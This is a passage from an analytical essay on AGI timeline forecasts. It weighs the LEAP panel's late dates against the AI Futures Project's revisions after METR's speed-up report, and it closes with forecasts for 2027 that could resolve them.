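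The institute has published only one set of AGI dates, so they cannot show whether the forecasters have changed their minds. In the spring survey, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave 2039 as their 25th percentile and 2065 as their 75th. The panel's next two surveys were on other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the possible benefits. The 2050 median therefore predates METR's report by half a year, and it also predates the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

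Different definitions explain only a few years of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's. Even if LEAP's conditions on price and the panel's vote added five years to the modellers' date for AI that can automate all white-collar work, the modellers would still give at least a 35% chance by the end of 2032, assuming nobody slowed development. The experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039.

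### Whether each side moved far enough

A forecaster who sees a 4% chance that the speed-up from AI is at least 1.7 starts with odds of 1 to 24. To reach an even chance, the forecaster would need METR's findings to be 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one. If they were ten times as likely, the chance would rise to 29%. Ten seems easier to defend than 24, given METR's wide range and the other explanations. Filtering the model on 1.7 instead treats that number as known.

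But the 4% came from the model, which its authors never fully trusted, and their own starting odds may well have been higher. They were right to move their dates much earlier. Still, Lifland moved his by more than two years in three months, which requires more confidence in METR's central estimate than the public evidence supports.

Some of the move was also overdue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Before the latest change, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and then to November 2027. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so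 they are only weak evidence that the earlier ones were too small.

The fact that other forecasters moved at the same time isn't independent confirmation either, because they had the same report to read. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can replace human researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

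How far LEAP's experts should move their forecasts depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to AGI, which METR did not study. Tadepalli points out that people with late dates often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this leads quickly to AI that can do everything else, because other work needs data that nobody has collected. Suppose the report raises someone's estimate of the chance of automated AI research by 2028 from 10% to 50%. If that person thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI would follow within a few years, their estimate of the chance of AGI by the early 2030s should rise by 36 percentage points (0.9 × 0.4). It should rise by only 10 points if they think there is a 25% chance that AGI would follow.

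The panel's response to what it had already seen is harder to excuse. Its forecasts of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all proved too low, two of them before the spring survey closed. An increase of 0.2 on Silver's scale is a small response to those misses, unless the experts think benchmarks are weak evidence of AI's importance in 2040, as some of them surely do.

### What to watch in 2027

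Several of these forecasts can fail within a year or so:

| Date | What the forecast implies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Even chance that AI can replace human researchers | Filtered model, Lifland and colleagues |
| Mid 2027 | Claude leads research inside Anthropic | Todd's extrapolation, cited by Mowshowitz |
| End of 2027 | 35% to 65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues |
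| 2028 | Even chance of an 80% time horizon of 8 hours | LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2030 | Even chance of the same horizon | LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute |

The time-horizon question will probably resolve first. The rough conversion of METR's November result gave an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. The horizon would pass 8 hours in January 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in March if it doubled every seven. In either case, the experts' median forecast would be almost three years too late. That would be some evidence that they underestimate the pace of progress, though an expert can still believe that completing eight-hour software tasks is a long way from doing 90% of the work in every office job.

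The forecast that AI will replace human researchers is a stronger test, but a lopsided one. Suppose the modellers give it a 60% chance of happening in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the result favours the modellers by 6 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by only 2.25 to 1 (0.9/0.4), because the modellers also allowed for a later date. The filtered model's forecast is riskier and could look wrong by the summer.

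Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has reached that point, since the definition depends on what the company would rather give up. The slope of Anthropic's capability index is easier to measure, if Anthropic lets someone publish it. dprkay reads the current trend as 29 points a year. A gain of about 29 points in 2027 would fit nostalgebraist's account of a single lasting change. If AI's help is compounding, the gain should be clearly larger, and larger in the second half of the year than in the first. Anthropic has also set a formal threshold of overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. If Anthropic confirms this, METR's estimate will be easier to trust.

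LEAP's late dates would gain the most support if AI took over research at the leading companies but other office work still needed people long afterwards, which would be evidence for the bottleneck that Tadepalli describes. If governments or companies deliberately slowed development, the results would test neither side, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown.
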